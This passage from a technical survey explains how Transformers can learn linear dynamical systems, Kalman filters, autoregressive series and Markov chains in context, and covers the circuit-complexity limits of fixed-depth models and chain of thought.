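After each repeated layer, a linear map adds $\alpha x_t$ to complete the step. The last layer turns the solution into a prediction. It reads one copy of $z_t$ and writes the result over the other.

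The causal mask biases causal kernel descent but not this iteration. Here the running solution appears only in the query, and the keys and values are original states, so position $t$ never uses the unfinished solutions of earlier positions. Each position solves its own least-squares problem from the transitions available to it.

Take the one-dimensional example again, with $w$ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The best single step size for this range is $\alpha=0.314$. On a long prompt, the predictions make up the following multiples of the correct value:

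| Richardson steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0.3$ | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| $w=0.9$ | 1.65 | 0.57 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0.97 |

The first column shows the result of a single gradient step, which is too small for one system and too large for the other. Further steps correct both errors with the same weights.

Theorem 1 states that for long enough prompts, some network with depth of order $\log T$ satisfies

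$$\sup_W\;\mathbb E\,\|\hat y_T-Wx_T\|^2\;\le\;K\,\frac{\log T}{T},$$

where $\hat y_T$ is its prediction and the constant $K$ depends on the dimension, the noise level and $w_{\max}$. The error has two main parts. The least-squares estimate differs from $W$ because the data are noisy, which contributes the $\log T/T$. The network also stops after finitely many Richardson steps, and since that part shrinks exponentially, a number of steps proportional to $\log T$ makes it equally small. The proof must also deal with rare prompts on which $X_T$ is nearly singular or unusually large. The iteration can be inaccurate or even diverge on these, but they are so unlikely that they hardly affect the average.

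The step size does not depend on prompt length, so a longer prompt only requires more copies of the same layer. In the example, nine steps reduce the squared iteration error to a thousandth of its initial value, which is enough for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Seventeen steps reduce it to a millionth, which is enough for a million tokens, whereas the rotation stack needs as many layers as tokens.

But the constant in front of the logarithm can be large. For 15-dimensional states with $w_{\max}=0.9$, the cautious bounds in the proof give well over 1,000 layers at 1,000 tokens. The depth depends on how unevenly the states can spread, and the spread can become more uneven as $w_{\max}$ approaches one.

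### Could a fixed depth be enough?

Cole and colleagues left open whether a fixed number of layers could make the error vanish on long prompts, and no later paper appears to answer this. A short calculation suggests that it can, if the tokens hold more of the past. With unit noise, the average of $x_sx_{s-1}$ approaches $w/(1-w^2)$, and the average of $x_sx_{s-3}$ approaches $w^3/(1-w^2)$. Their difference is

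$$\frac{w-w^3}{1-w^2}=w .$$

So if every token also contains the state from three steps earlier, a single linear layer with query $x_T$, keys $x_{s-1}-x_{s-3}$ and values $x_s$ predicts $wx_T$ in the limit, for every $w$. The same cancellation works for all the symmetric matrices in Theorem 1. This does not contradict Theorem 2, which assumes that each token holds only two states.

This shortcut is less useful than least squares. It needs the exact noise variance, whereas Richardson iteration needs only a rough range for the spread of the states. It also relies on $W$ being symmetric and uses the data poorly, with a squared error on long prompts about 30 times that of least squares at $w=0.9$. Still, it shows that the failure of one layer depends on the token format as well as depth.

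### The mesa-layer and its successors

Von Oswald and colleagues had already used linear layers to approximate the missing inverse. Their Proposition 2 concerns the squared error over the observed transitions plus a penalty $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$ on the matrix $\Phi$. It states that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate

$$\Bigl(\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}x_sx_s^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}x_t$$

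at every position in parallel, with an error that falls as the stack gets deeper. One gradient step applied to this transformed vector then gives the regularised least-squares prediction. The proposition takes suitably constructed tokens as given and, unlike Theorem 1, does not bound the error for a given prompt length.

Their mesa-layer replaces the whole stack. It receives queries $q_t$, keys $k_s$ and values $v_s$ like ordinary attention, but outputs $\hat\Phi_tq_t$, where

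$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\frac12\sum_{s=1}^{t}\|v_s-\Phi k_s\|^2+\frac1{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2 .$$

With $k_s=x_{s-1}$, $v_s=x_s$ and $q_t=x_t$, this is the regularised least-squares prediction. The layer starts from $R_0=\lambda I$ and updates the inverse matrix $R_t$ by the Sherman–Morrison formula

$$R_t=R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t}.$$

The estimate itself then changes by

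$$\hat\Phi_t=\hat\Phi_{t-1}+(v_t-\hat\Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top R_t .$$

A Kaczmarz step has the same form, with $I/\|k_t\|^2$ in place of $R_t$. Under steady noise, $R_t$ shrinks roughly like $1/t$, so each new transition changes the estimate less and the noise averages out.

The mesa-layer needs two more matrix–vector products and two more vector products per token than linear attention. Its memory use does not grow with the length of the prompt.

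*MesaNet*, the version that trains in parallel, splits a sequence into chunks and solves the least-squares equations with the conjugate gradient method. A stopping criterion lets easy tokens take fewer steps than hard ones. According to the paper, the biggest shortcoming is the extra computation at test time. The paper suggests starting each solution from the previous token's, or training with conjugate gradients and switching to the Sherman–Morrison recursion for generation, which could work if the layer forgets almost none of its past.

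Lai and colleagues extend the looped approach beyond linear rules in two ways. One version computes nonlinear features of the states and applies linear attention to them repeatedly. The other uses a standard optimiser instead of attention to fit the weights of a small forecasting model to the prompt at test time. On equations for a substance that both drifts and diffuses, a forecasting model with only 17 parameters recovered the ratio of the two effects for systems harder than those used in training. It reached almost the limit of numerical precision when its weights started from the identity or from pretrained values, but failed when they started from random values. These equations are deterministic, so the result shows how well the optimisation works but provides little evidence about noise.

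### Hidden states and the Kalman filter

So far the prompt has contained the states themselves. Often we observe only noisy measurements $y_t$ of a hidden state:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\xi_t,\qquad y_t=Gx_t+\nu_t .$$

If the matrices and the noise variances are known, the Kalman filter gives the best linear estimate of the state. In its long-run form it repeats

$$\hat x_t=(A-KG)\,\hat x_{t-1}+Ky_{t-1},$$

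where the fixed matrix $K$, the gain, determines how strongly a new measurement corrects the estimate.

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, construct one softmax layer that stays within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of this filter at all times. Each token contains a past estimate, the measurement that went with it, and the products of their coordinates. From each of the last $H$ tokens, the value matrix computes one Kalman update $\tilde x_i$. The layer then averages these updates with weights proportional to

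$$e^{-\beta\|\tilde x_i-\tilde x_t\|^2}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, only updates very close to the newest one, $\tilde x_t$, receive noticeable weight, so the average is almost $\tilde x_t$. Each output becomes part of the next token, so errors could build up, but they stay bounded because a stable filter shrinks old errors at every step. For a window of $H$ tokens and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the required $\beta$ grows like $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. In a one-dimensional system whose filter halves old errors at each step, a window of ten tokens and an accuracy of 0.1 require a $\beta$ of about 7,400.

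With a window of length $H=1$, the construction is exactly the Kalman filter, and the softmax has no effect. Longer windows only add older updates that the softmax must suppress. The theorem proves only that softmax need not disturb a filter whose matrices are already in the weights. A different system requires different weights, so the layer doesn't learn in context.

Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, put the system's parameters in the prompt instead. The same weights can serve many systems, but the prompt has to describe each one. They break the Kalman recursions into matrix products, divisions and other operations that a Transformer can carry out. When each measurement is a single number, the filter's matrix inversion becomes a division. Their trained models came close to the Kalman filter, and accuracy declined only gradually when they withheld the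 matrix $A$. The construction does not explain how the models worked without it.

*Transformers Can Solve Non-Linear and Non-Markovian Filtering Problems in Continuous Time* (2023) goes beyond linear systems to signals that are Gaussian given the observations. Its attention mechanism encodes an entire observed path as a finite-dimensional vector, and different paths get different vectors if they come from a suitably limited set.

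For unknown linear systems, a Transformer can avoid estimating the hidden state. Unrolling the Kalman filter expresses its estimate as a weighted sum of past measurements, with weights that shrink exponentially with age. If $A-KG$ halves vectors, a measurement ten steps older has about a thousandth of the weight. A window of recent measurements therefore contains nearly everything the filter uses, and least squares can learn the weights from the prompt. Vladarean and colleagues point out that the Richardson construction also works with such windows. A Transformer can therefore approximate the Kalman filter even when the prompt does not give the filter's matrices, but this requires larger tokens, and cutting off the past adds a further error.

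### Autoregressive time series

The same idea underlies theories of Transformers for time series. In an autoregressive process of order $q$, each number is a weighted sum of the previous $q$ numbers plus noise. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models*, prove that one Transformer can fit any such process up to a maximum order $q_{\max}$, without knowing the coefficients or the order. Its first layers collect the previous values at each position, and the remaining layers perform gradient descent on the squared error. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the least-squares prediction, it needs

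$$\Bigl\lceil 2\kappa\log\frac{B_xB_w}{2\varepsilon}\Bigr\rceil+\Bigl\lceil\frac{q_{\max}}3\Bigr\rceil$$

layers with at most three heads each. Here $B_x$ bounds the size of the input windows, $B_w/2$ bounds the fitted coefficients, and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the data cover the possible directions. With $\kappa=10$, an error of one thousandth of the largest possible prediction takes 139 layers plus those that collect the past values.

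The attention weights are inner products with negative values set to zero. Each position also carries a vector with one entry per time step, so longer series need a wider network. The theorem compares the network with least squares, not with the true rule. Cole and colleagues also bound how far least squares is from $W$. A separate result on generalisation covers training series whose values depend only weakly on one another.

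*Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* is more pessimistic about single linear layers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues prove that even with the best weights for one fixed, stable autoregressive process, the layer's error is strictly higher than that of the best linear predictor at every finite prompt length $n$. For Gaussian processes, the gap shrinks like $1/n$.

The gap arises because attention multiplies the recent values by averages over the prompt. These averages fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt n$, which adds a squared error of order $1/n$. The competing linear predictor already has the right coefficients and does not need the rest of the prompt. The comparison therefore measures how much a layer loses by adapting to a system that requires no adaptation. When the system varies, the fixed coefficients no longer work, and the positive error in Theorem 2 is the more relevant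 limit.

Zhou and colleagues attribute that earlier lower bound largely to noise in the data. This explanation does not fit Theorem 2, which measures the distance to $wx_T$ and so excludes the unpredictable part of the next token. In the example with $w=0.6$, the layer still multiplies $x_T$ by the wrong number even after an infinitely long prompt.

They also prove that forecasts collapse exponentially to the mean when the layer repeatedly receives its own predictions. This is partly correct behaviour, since the best long-range forecast for a stable process also approaches the mean. For $w=0.5$, the best forecast ten steps ahead is about a thousandth of the current value. But the layer is still less accurate than the linear predictor at every horizon.

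Softmax weights are positive, which also limits which of these rules a single average can represent. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* found that attention recovered autoregressive rules accurately when all their coefficients had the same sign. The rule for an undamped oscillation, $x_{t+1}=2\cos\theta\,x_t-x_{t-1}$, doesn't meet this condition when $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, because its two coefficients then have opposite signs.

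The results differ in what they assume the network knows:

| Result | System | Target of the approximation | Layers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Unknown, states visible | $Wx_T$ | Order $\log T$ | Order $\log T/T$, squared |
| Von Oswald and colleagues, Proposition 2 | Unknown, states visible | Regularised least squares | Growing | Falls with depth, no rate in $T$ |
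| Goel and Bartlett | Known, states hidden | Kalman filter | 1 | At most $\varepsilon$ at all times |
| Wu and colleagues | Unknown, order at most $q_{\max}$ | Least squares | Order $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)+q_{\max}$ | At most $\varepsilon$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | One fixed process | Best linear predictor | 1 | Gap of order $1/n$, squared |

All of them assume that the rule stays the same throughout the prompt. If $W$ changes partway through, least squares mixes the two systems, and the longer the first part was, the more slowly the estimate adapts to the second. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) trained Transformers on sequences of 40 states that switched to a second random matrix at some point. Without information about when the switch occurred, the models closely matched a Bayesian method that averages over all possible change points. When positional information revealed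 the change point from the start, they matched a least-squares fit to the current segment alone. Trained models can thus learn which transitions to leave out, whereas the Richardson construction weights all transitions equally.

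## Random symbol sequences: Markov chains and n-grams

In a noisy linear system, a model can sensibly predict a single vector, because the noise only perturbs the next token. A finite vocabulary has nothing halfway between "cat" and "the", so the model has to output a probability for every symbol. It succeeds if these are close to the true probabilities.

The simplest random rule for symbols is a Markov chain. In a chain of order $k$, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last $k$ symbols:

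$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t).$$

An $n$-gram model predicts each symbol from the $n-1$ symbols before it, so it is a Markov chain of order $n-1$. For example, a bigram model is a first-order chain.

If all sequences come from the same Markov chain, a network can store the chain's transition probabilities. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that a single layer with $n-1$ heads can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. The construction uses hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Each head retrieves one of the last $n-1$ symbols, and the output matrix lists the next-symbol probabilities for every possible history. This matrix can be very large, since a trigram model with a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols has 100 million histories.

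When every sequence comes from its own chain, the model has to estimate the probabilities from the prompt instead.

### Counting what came next

Suppose the prompt 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 comes from a first-order chain. The current symbol, 0, occurred twice before, and 1 came next both times, so the observed frequency of 1 after 0 is 100%.

Two observations do not justify certainty, though. Let $p$ be the probability of 1 after 0, and suppose all values of $p$ were equally likely at the start. After two ones, the density of $p$ is proportional to $p^2$, and its mean is

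$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^3\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^2\,dp}=\frac{1/4}{1/3}=\frac34 .$$

The general formula is $(c+1)/(N+V)$, where $c$ is the number of times the candidate symbol has followed the current symbol, $N$ is the number of earlier occurrences of the current symbol, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Statisticians call this add-one or Laplace smoothing. Here it gives $(2+1)/(2+2)=3/4$.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) compares trained Transformers with this formula. In its experiments, the first symbol follows the chain's long-run frequencies, so the formula is slightly inexact. For the prompt above, the best estimate would be about 0.71, because starting at 0 is weak evidence that the chain spends much of its time there. The difference disappears on long prompts.

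### Two layers that find earlier occurrences

An induction head is a circuit that completes the pattern A B … A with B. Researchers first described it in trained language models. Edelman and colleagues give explicit weights for a version that averages over all earlier occurrences of A.

Each symbol enters as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the symbol's coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The first layer gives the previous position a score of $c$ and every other position a score of 0. For large $c$, this produces the same augmented tokens as for linear rules, with the previous symbol stored alongside the current one. In the second layer, the query is the current symbol, the key at each position is the stored previous symbol, and the value is the symbol at that position. The score is $c$ if the query and key match and 0 otherwise.

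| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Previous symbol | start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score for the current symbol 0 | 0 | $c$ | 0 | 0 | $c$ | 0 | 0 |

For large $c$, positions 2 and 5 share the attention equally. Both hold a 1, so the output is the observed frequency of 100%.

The table assumes a start marker before the first symbol. Without one, position 1 can attend only to itself in the first layer, so it stores 0 as its own predecessor. The second layer would then count a transition from 0 to 0 that never happened.

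The start marker can also supply the smoothing. If its score is $c+\log V$ and its value gives each symbol a share of $1/V$, it has the same effect as $V$ additional observations, one of each symbol. In the example, the two real matches have weight 1 each and the marker has weight 2, half of which goes to the symbol 1, so the output is $(2+1)/(2+2)=3/4$. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes induction heads whose start token supplies extra counts this way. It also mentions a proof that a single layer of Mamba, an architecture without attention, can perform Laplace smoothing on Markov chains.

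For one-hot tokens, the least-squares matrix maps each symbol to the average of its successors, so the inverse in the least-squares formula only has to divide by the number of earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Softmax does this division automatically, and so provides the inverse that a single gradient step lacked on linear rules.

The result is exact only in the limit of large $c$, because every position without a match has a weight of $e^{-c}$ relative to a match. If the current symbol occurred only once before in a prompt of $T$ symbols, these relative weights add up to nearly $Te^{-c}$. With $c=2\log T$, or about 14 for 1,000 symbols, the error is at most about $1/T$. On typical prompts from a chain, the number of matches grows with the prompt, so a fixed $c$ leaves a small constant error. For example, if half the positions match and $c=5$, 0.7% of the attention goes to positions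 without a match.

The constructed network outputs probabilities, but a language model's final softmax needs their logarithms as input. Edelman and colleagues approximate the logarithm with a linear function and report that this can come close to the best possible loss.

### Why one layer is not enough

A single layer would have to identify a symbol's predecessor and retrieve the symbol in the same step. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a layer with $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $b$ bits of precision can do this only if the product $hmb$ grows at least in proportion to the prompt length. Two layers can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector dimension and precision that grows like the logarithm of the length.

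The proof imagines two people. Alice has a list of bits $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and Bob has a number $i$. Alice sends Bob one message, from which he has to work out $f_i$. Since she does not know $i$, her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Together they can write the sequence

$$e_1\,f_1\,e_2\,f_2\,\dots\,e_k\,f_k\;?$$

in which $e_i$ is a question mark and all the other $e$'s are 0. The symbol after the earlier question mark is the bit that Bob wants, so an induction head would find it for him.

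In a single layer, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of two sums over positions. Alice can sum the terms for her own symbols and send Bob only the totals, which takes about $hmb$ bits. If $hmb$ were much smaller than $k$, her message would be impossibly short. This argument fails with a second layer, because the vector at the position of $f_i$ then also depends on $e_i$, which Alice does not know.

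The task in this theorem is to copy the symbol after the latest occurrence. In the sequence above, the question mark occurs only once before the end, so copying and averaging give the same answer and the bound applies to both.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound for contexts of three symbols. For a prompt of a million symbols and 20 bits of precision, twice the number of heads plus the embedding dimension must exceed 16,000. At 1,000 symbols the same formula requires only 17, so the bound is weak for short prompts. Both theorems concern worst-case prompts, which a random chain might rarely produce. Still, Edelman and colleagues found that one-layer models failed to learn the task in training.

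### Contexts of several symbols

In a chain of order $k$, a position matches if the $k$ symbols before it equal the last $k$ symbols of the prompt. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) uses $k$ heads in the first layer, each copying a symbol from a different distance. The second layer counts how many of the $k$ symbols agree, and for large $c$ only complete matches keep noticeable weight. The construction works for any fixed pattern of dependence between positions, not only dependence on the most recent symbols. For example, the prompt can consist of separate pairs in which each output depends on the input before it.

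Rajaraman and colleagues show that one head per layer is enough if the network is deeper. Each layer merges two adjacent stretches of text, so a position holds two symbols after one layer, four after two and eight after three. They give the total depth for order $k$ as $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$, but this seems to leave out the final matching layer. For $k=1$ the formula gives a single layer, which the lower bound rules out for long prompts. With the matching layer, the depth is $1+\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$, or four layers for order 7.

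The construction in their main theorem needs only three layers for any order $k$. A single head can pack the last $k$ symbols into one vector by giving older symbols larger weights, much as digits have different place values. For example, when $k=2$, the newer symbol could have weight 1 and the older one weight 3. The prompt 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 ends in 1 0, which becomes the vector (1, 3), where the first entry is the weight on 0 and the second is the weight on 1.

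| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols before it | 0 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 1 |
| Their vector | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Inner product with (1, 3) | 6 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| The same after scaling to length one | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Only position 5 has the right context, but the plain inner product is larger at positions 4 and 7. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the vector at each position, can correct this by scaling all vectors to length one. Position 5, which holds a 1, then receives the attention.

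The three layers compute the code for the last $k$ symbols including the current one, the code for the $k$ symbols before it, and the match between the two. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) removes a layer. Its first layer computes only the code for the preceding symbols, and the feed-forward network then turns this into the other code by removing the oldest symbol and adding the current one. The network can identify the oldest symbol because the weights are powers of three, so that symbol always contributes more than two thirds of the total. Two layers with one head each are therefore enough for Markov chains of every order.

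| Construction | Order | Layers | Heads in first layer | Other components | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 1 | None | Order $\log T$ |
| Nichani and colleagues | $k$ | 2 | $k$ | None | Order $\log T$ |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, attention only | $k$ | $1+\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ | 1 | None | Order $\log T$ |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, main theorem | $k$ | 3 | 1 | Feed-forward, normalisation | Order $\log T+k$ |
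| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | $k$ | 2 | 1 | Feed-forward, normalisation | Order $\log T+k$ |

With this precision, the error is of order $1/T$ in every row.

The compact constructions need large weights. With $k$ heads, a complete match always scores at least one point more than a partial match. With a single head and $k=8$, two contexts that differ only in the newest symbol can have a similarity of 0.99999995. To separate them in a prompt of 1,000 symbols, the attention scores must be multiplied by about 300 million, compared with 14 for the version with eight heads.

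It is therefore surprising how well small models learn such chains. Rajaraman and colleagues trained models with one head per layer and found that two-layer models learned chains up to order 4 and three-layer models learned chains of order 8, the highest order they tried. Edelman and colleagues had found that single-head models did no better than bigrams on second-order chains, but their models were attention-only.

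The other components probably explain the difference. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a two-layer attention-only model cannot form an induction head of order $k$ if its first layer has at most $k-3$ heads and attends by position alone. *What One Cannot, Two Can* also reports a trained two-layer model whose first layer resembles the construction. On third-order chains, that layer's attention increased over the last three positions and was zero at earlier ones.

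### Contexts that have not occurred before

If the current context is new, the observed frequency is zero divided by zero. This happens often for high orders, because a chain of order $k$ over $V$ symbols has $V^k$ contexts. Even with two symbols, a chain of order 8 has 256 contexts.

Whether shorter matches help depends on the chain. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares two ways of drawing random chains. In one, each context's next-symbol probabilities are drawn independently, so a shorter match provides no information. In the other, contexts that end in the same symbols tend to have similar next-symbol probabilities, so a shorter match can help.

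A moderate value of $c$ lets the second layer use such similarities. In the version with $k$ heads, a position that matches all but one symbol gets $e^{-c}$ times the weight of a complete match, or 14% for $c=2$. *Learning Source Structure* describes this interpolation between partial matches. A finite $c$ can therefore predict better than the limit of infinite $c$, which makes the proofs exact.

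### How training reaches the construction

Edelman and colleagues observed that the model first predicts all symbols with equal probability, then uses their overall frequencies in the prompt, and finally learns the transitions between them. On the prompt 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, the probability of 1 would go from 1/2 to 4/7 and then to about 3/4. The middle stage appears to delay the last one, because models learned faster from chains whose overall frequencies were uninformative.

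Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the first-order construction in a simplified model. They fix most weights at zero and train the positional scores of layer 1, then the matching scores of layer 2. Early in training, the gradient in layer 1 measures how much information each earlier position carries about the current symbol. In a chain, the previous position carries the most, because older symbols influence the current one only through the previous symbol. So the score for that position grows fastest.

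The trained model also predicts well on chains unlike those in training, provided no transition is too rare. The proof does not extend to $k$ heads, which would all start out alike but have to specialise in different positions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* also proves convergence only for first-order chains, using a reduced version of its architecture and assuming that the feed-forward network already works correctly.

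### Many short chains and one linear layer

*Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* gives the model many short sequences from the same unknown two-state chain. Each has $d+1$ states and forms a single token. The last sequence lacks its final state, which one linear attention layer has to predict. The output has the form

$$\hat y=b^\top G\,A\,x,$$

where $x$ holds the $d$ known states of the unfinished sequence, $G$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the complete sequences $z$, and the weights supply the vector $b$ and the matrix $A$.

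The output depends on $b$ and $A$ only through sums of products of their entries. If one treats these sums as free variables $X$, the training loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum $X^*$. For sequences of length two, the paper gives a formula for the best weights. On long prompts, the formula simplifies to a layer that multiplies $x$ by $1/q$ times the share of sequences that read 1 1, where $q$ is the probability that a sequence starts at 1. The layer's output tends to $p_{11}x$, where $p_{11}$ is the probability of staying at 1.

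The prediction is therefore correct when the unfinished sequence starts at 1. When it starts at 0, the layer always outputs 0, whatever the true probability of moving to 1, because its output is linear in $x$ and has no constant term. Representing the state by one-hot vectors instead of the numbers 0 and 1 would avoid this failure.

For longer sequences, the layer usually cannot reach $X^*$ because it has $(d+1)^2$ adjustable parameters, while $X^*$ has $d(d+1)(d+2)/2$ entries. At length three, for example, nine parameters would have to satisfy twelve equations.

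The NP-hardness result concerns the step from $X^*$ back to the weights. According to Theorem 3.5, it is NP-hard, as $d$ grows, to find $b$ and $A$ that satisfy

$$X_{ii,j}=b_iA_{ij},\qquad X_{ik,j}=b_iA_{kj}+b_kA_{ij}\quad(i\ne k).$$

A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Markov chains are still easy to predict by counting transitions, and the theorem does not imply that training a Transformer on them is hard.

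Even this narrow claim is doubtful. For each $j$, the equations state that the entries of $X$ are the coefficients of the product

$$\Bigl(\sum_i b_iz_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k A_{kj}z_k\Bigr).$$

One can therefore find $b$ quickly with standard linear algebra, by factoring $d$ quadratic expressions and checking whether they share a factor. The proof sketch fixes some of the unknowns to encode a known hard problem, but it includes the caveat that the Transformer's equations have further constraints, so it may establish hardness only for a broader class of equations. The shortage of adjustable numbers is stronger evidence that one linear layer is too limited.

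### Accepting strings and generating them

Much of the theory of Transformers concerns recognisers, which read a whole string and then accept or reject it. In *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) ask which of these results also hold for language models, which generate strings.

A model can generate the set containing the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on by looking only at the current symbol. After an a, the next symbol must be b, and at the start or after a b, the string may end or continue with a. A recogniser has to determine at the end whether every step was allowed. Softmax Transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings can generate this set but cannot recognise it, because repeating a symbol never changes whether they accept a string, so they would have to accept both ab and aab or reject both. The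 advantage of generating is small, however, since the same models cannot generate repetitions of aab.

Adding probabilities can also create a difference between two otherwise equivalent types of automata. A finite automaton reads a string while moving between finitely many states. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and next symbol determine the move, while a nondeterministic one may have several options. Among counter-free automata, which cannot track whether a repeated pattern has occurred an even number of times, deterministic and nondeterministic automata accept the same sets of strings. But when their moves have probabilities, the nondeterministic ones can produce more distributions.

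For example, suppose an automaton starts in one of two hidden modes with equal probability and then writes a's. In one mode it continues with probability 1/2 at each step, and in the other with probability 1/3. The probability of another a is 0.417 at the start, 0.433 after one a and 0.449 after two, and keeps rising towards 1/2 because each additional a makes the first mode more likely. A deterministic finite automaton has only one set of next-symbol probabilities per state, so it cannot produce infinitely many different values. It needs only one state to accept the same strings, since every string of a's is possible.

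Yang and colleagues prove that Transformers with hard attention and no positional encodings match only the deterministic type. Someone who knew only the results about recognisers could wrongly conclude that these Transformers match both types.

If the output only marks each next symbol as allowed or forbidden, these hard-attention models can generate exactly the same sets of strings that they can recognise. They cannot recognise PARITY, the set of strings with an odd number of ones, so they cannot generate exactly that set. Yang and colleagues note that good techniques do not yet exist for proving such impossibility results when the output gives actual probabilities.

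## Rules that need long computation

When a deterministic rule sets the next token, a network has no noise to average out or probabilities to estimate, so it can fail only because it cannot do the computation. A Transformer that answers immediately uses the same number of layers for every prompt, and some simple rules appear to need more computation than a fixed number of layers can do.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each token of the prompt is one way of rearranging them. The next token should be the combined effect of all $n$ rearrangements,

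$$g_n\circ\cdots\circ g_2\circ g_1 .$$

Applying the rearrangements to the cups one at a time takes $n$ steps. Combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs is faster, since 1,024 rearrangements become 512, then 256, and only one is left after ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the prompt. With five cups, the order of the rearrangements matters, and nobody knows how to combine them in a fixed number of rounds without an enormous amount of parallel work. If each token instead turned a dial by some number of notches, a network could add up all the turns at once, in any order.

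### What a fixed number of layers can compute

TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs one if more than half of its inputs are ones. Each gate can have any number of inputs.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by Merrill and Sabharwal, proves that a Transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits for a prompt of $n$ tokens. Each layer adds, multiplies, divides and exponentiates. Constant-depth circuits can do all of this, including adding $n$ numbers at once, and a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth constant. The paper suggests that any model parallel enough to train at massive scale will probably have similar limits.

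In 1986 David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five elements is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solved by circuits of depth $\log n$ whose gates have at most two inputs. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most researchers believe but no one has proved, then tracking five or more cups is beyond TC⁰, and no fixed-depth Transformer of this kind can do it for all prompt lengths. With four cups or fewer, the permutations have enough structure that TC⁰ circuits can compose them.

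*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) gives another example. A Transformer can check whether the brackets in a formula such as $(0\wedge\neg1)\vee(\neg0\wedge1)$ match, but if the same conjecture holds, no Transformer can correctly determine the truth value of every such formula.

The conjecture remains unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC⁰ might even equal P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

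The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- **Depth** stays fixed as the prompt grows. The rotation stack, with as many layers as tokens, and the Richardson construction, with on the order of $\log T$ layers, therefore fall outside it. The two-layer induction heads fall within it.
- **Precision** is limited, but the limit can be generous. Chiang extends the bound from $\log n$ bits to any polynomial number of bits. It also holds for exact softmax attention if the output never comes extremely close to the boundary between yes and no.
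- **Prompt length** is unbounded. If prompts never exceed 1,024 rearrangements, a network with a few more than ten layers could follow the pairwise method.

The limits are stricter, and don't depend on a conjecture, when a Transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such Transformers, if they have fixed depth and round after every addition, stay within AC⁰, the version of TC⁰ without MAJORITY gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot compute PARITY, so the softmax Transformers that can compute it need more bits for longer strings.

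### Generating intermediate tokens

Tracking the cups becomes easy if the network can write down the arrangement after every move. To generate each new token, it then only has to apply one move to the last arrangement. This is the idea behind chain of thought, in which a model generates intermediate tokens before its answer. The depth of one pass stays the same, but every generated token goes back into the first layer, so the total computation can be much longer.

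*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that predictors without attention can carry out long computations by generating intermediate tokens. Each predictor computes a weighted sum of the bits so far and outputs 1 if the sum is large enough, as one gate of a threshold circuit does. A circuit with $T$ gates therefore takes $T$ generated tokens. Threshold circuits can carry out any Turing machine computation with polynomial overhead, so these predictors can too.

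A single linear predictor cannot compute PARITY, but a series of them can, using only on the order of $\log n$ tokens. Malach uses different weights for every step, however, so a longer computation needs a larger model.

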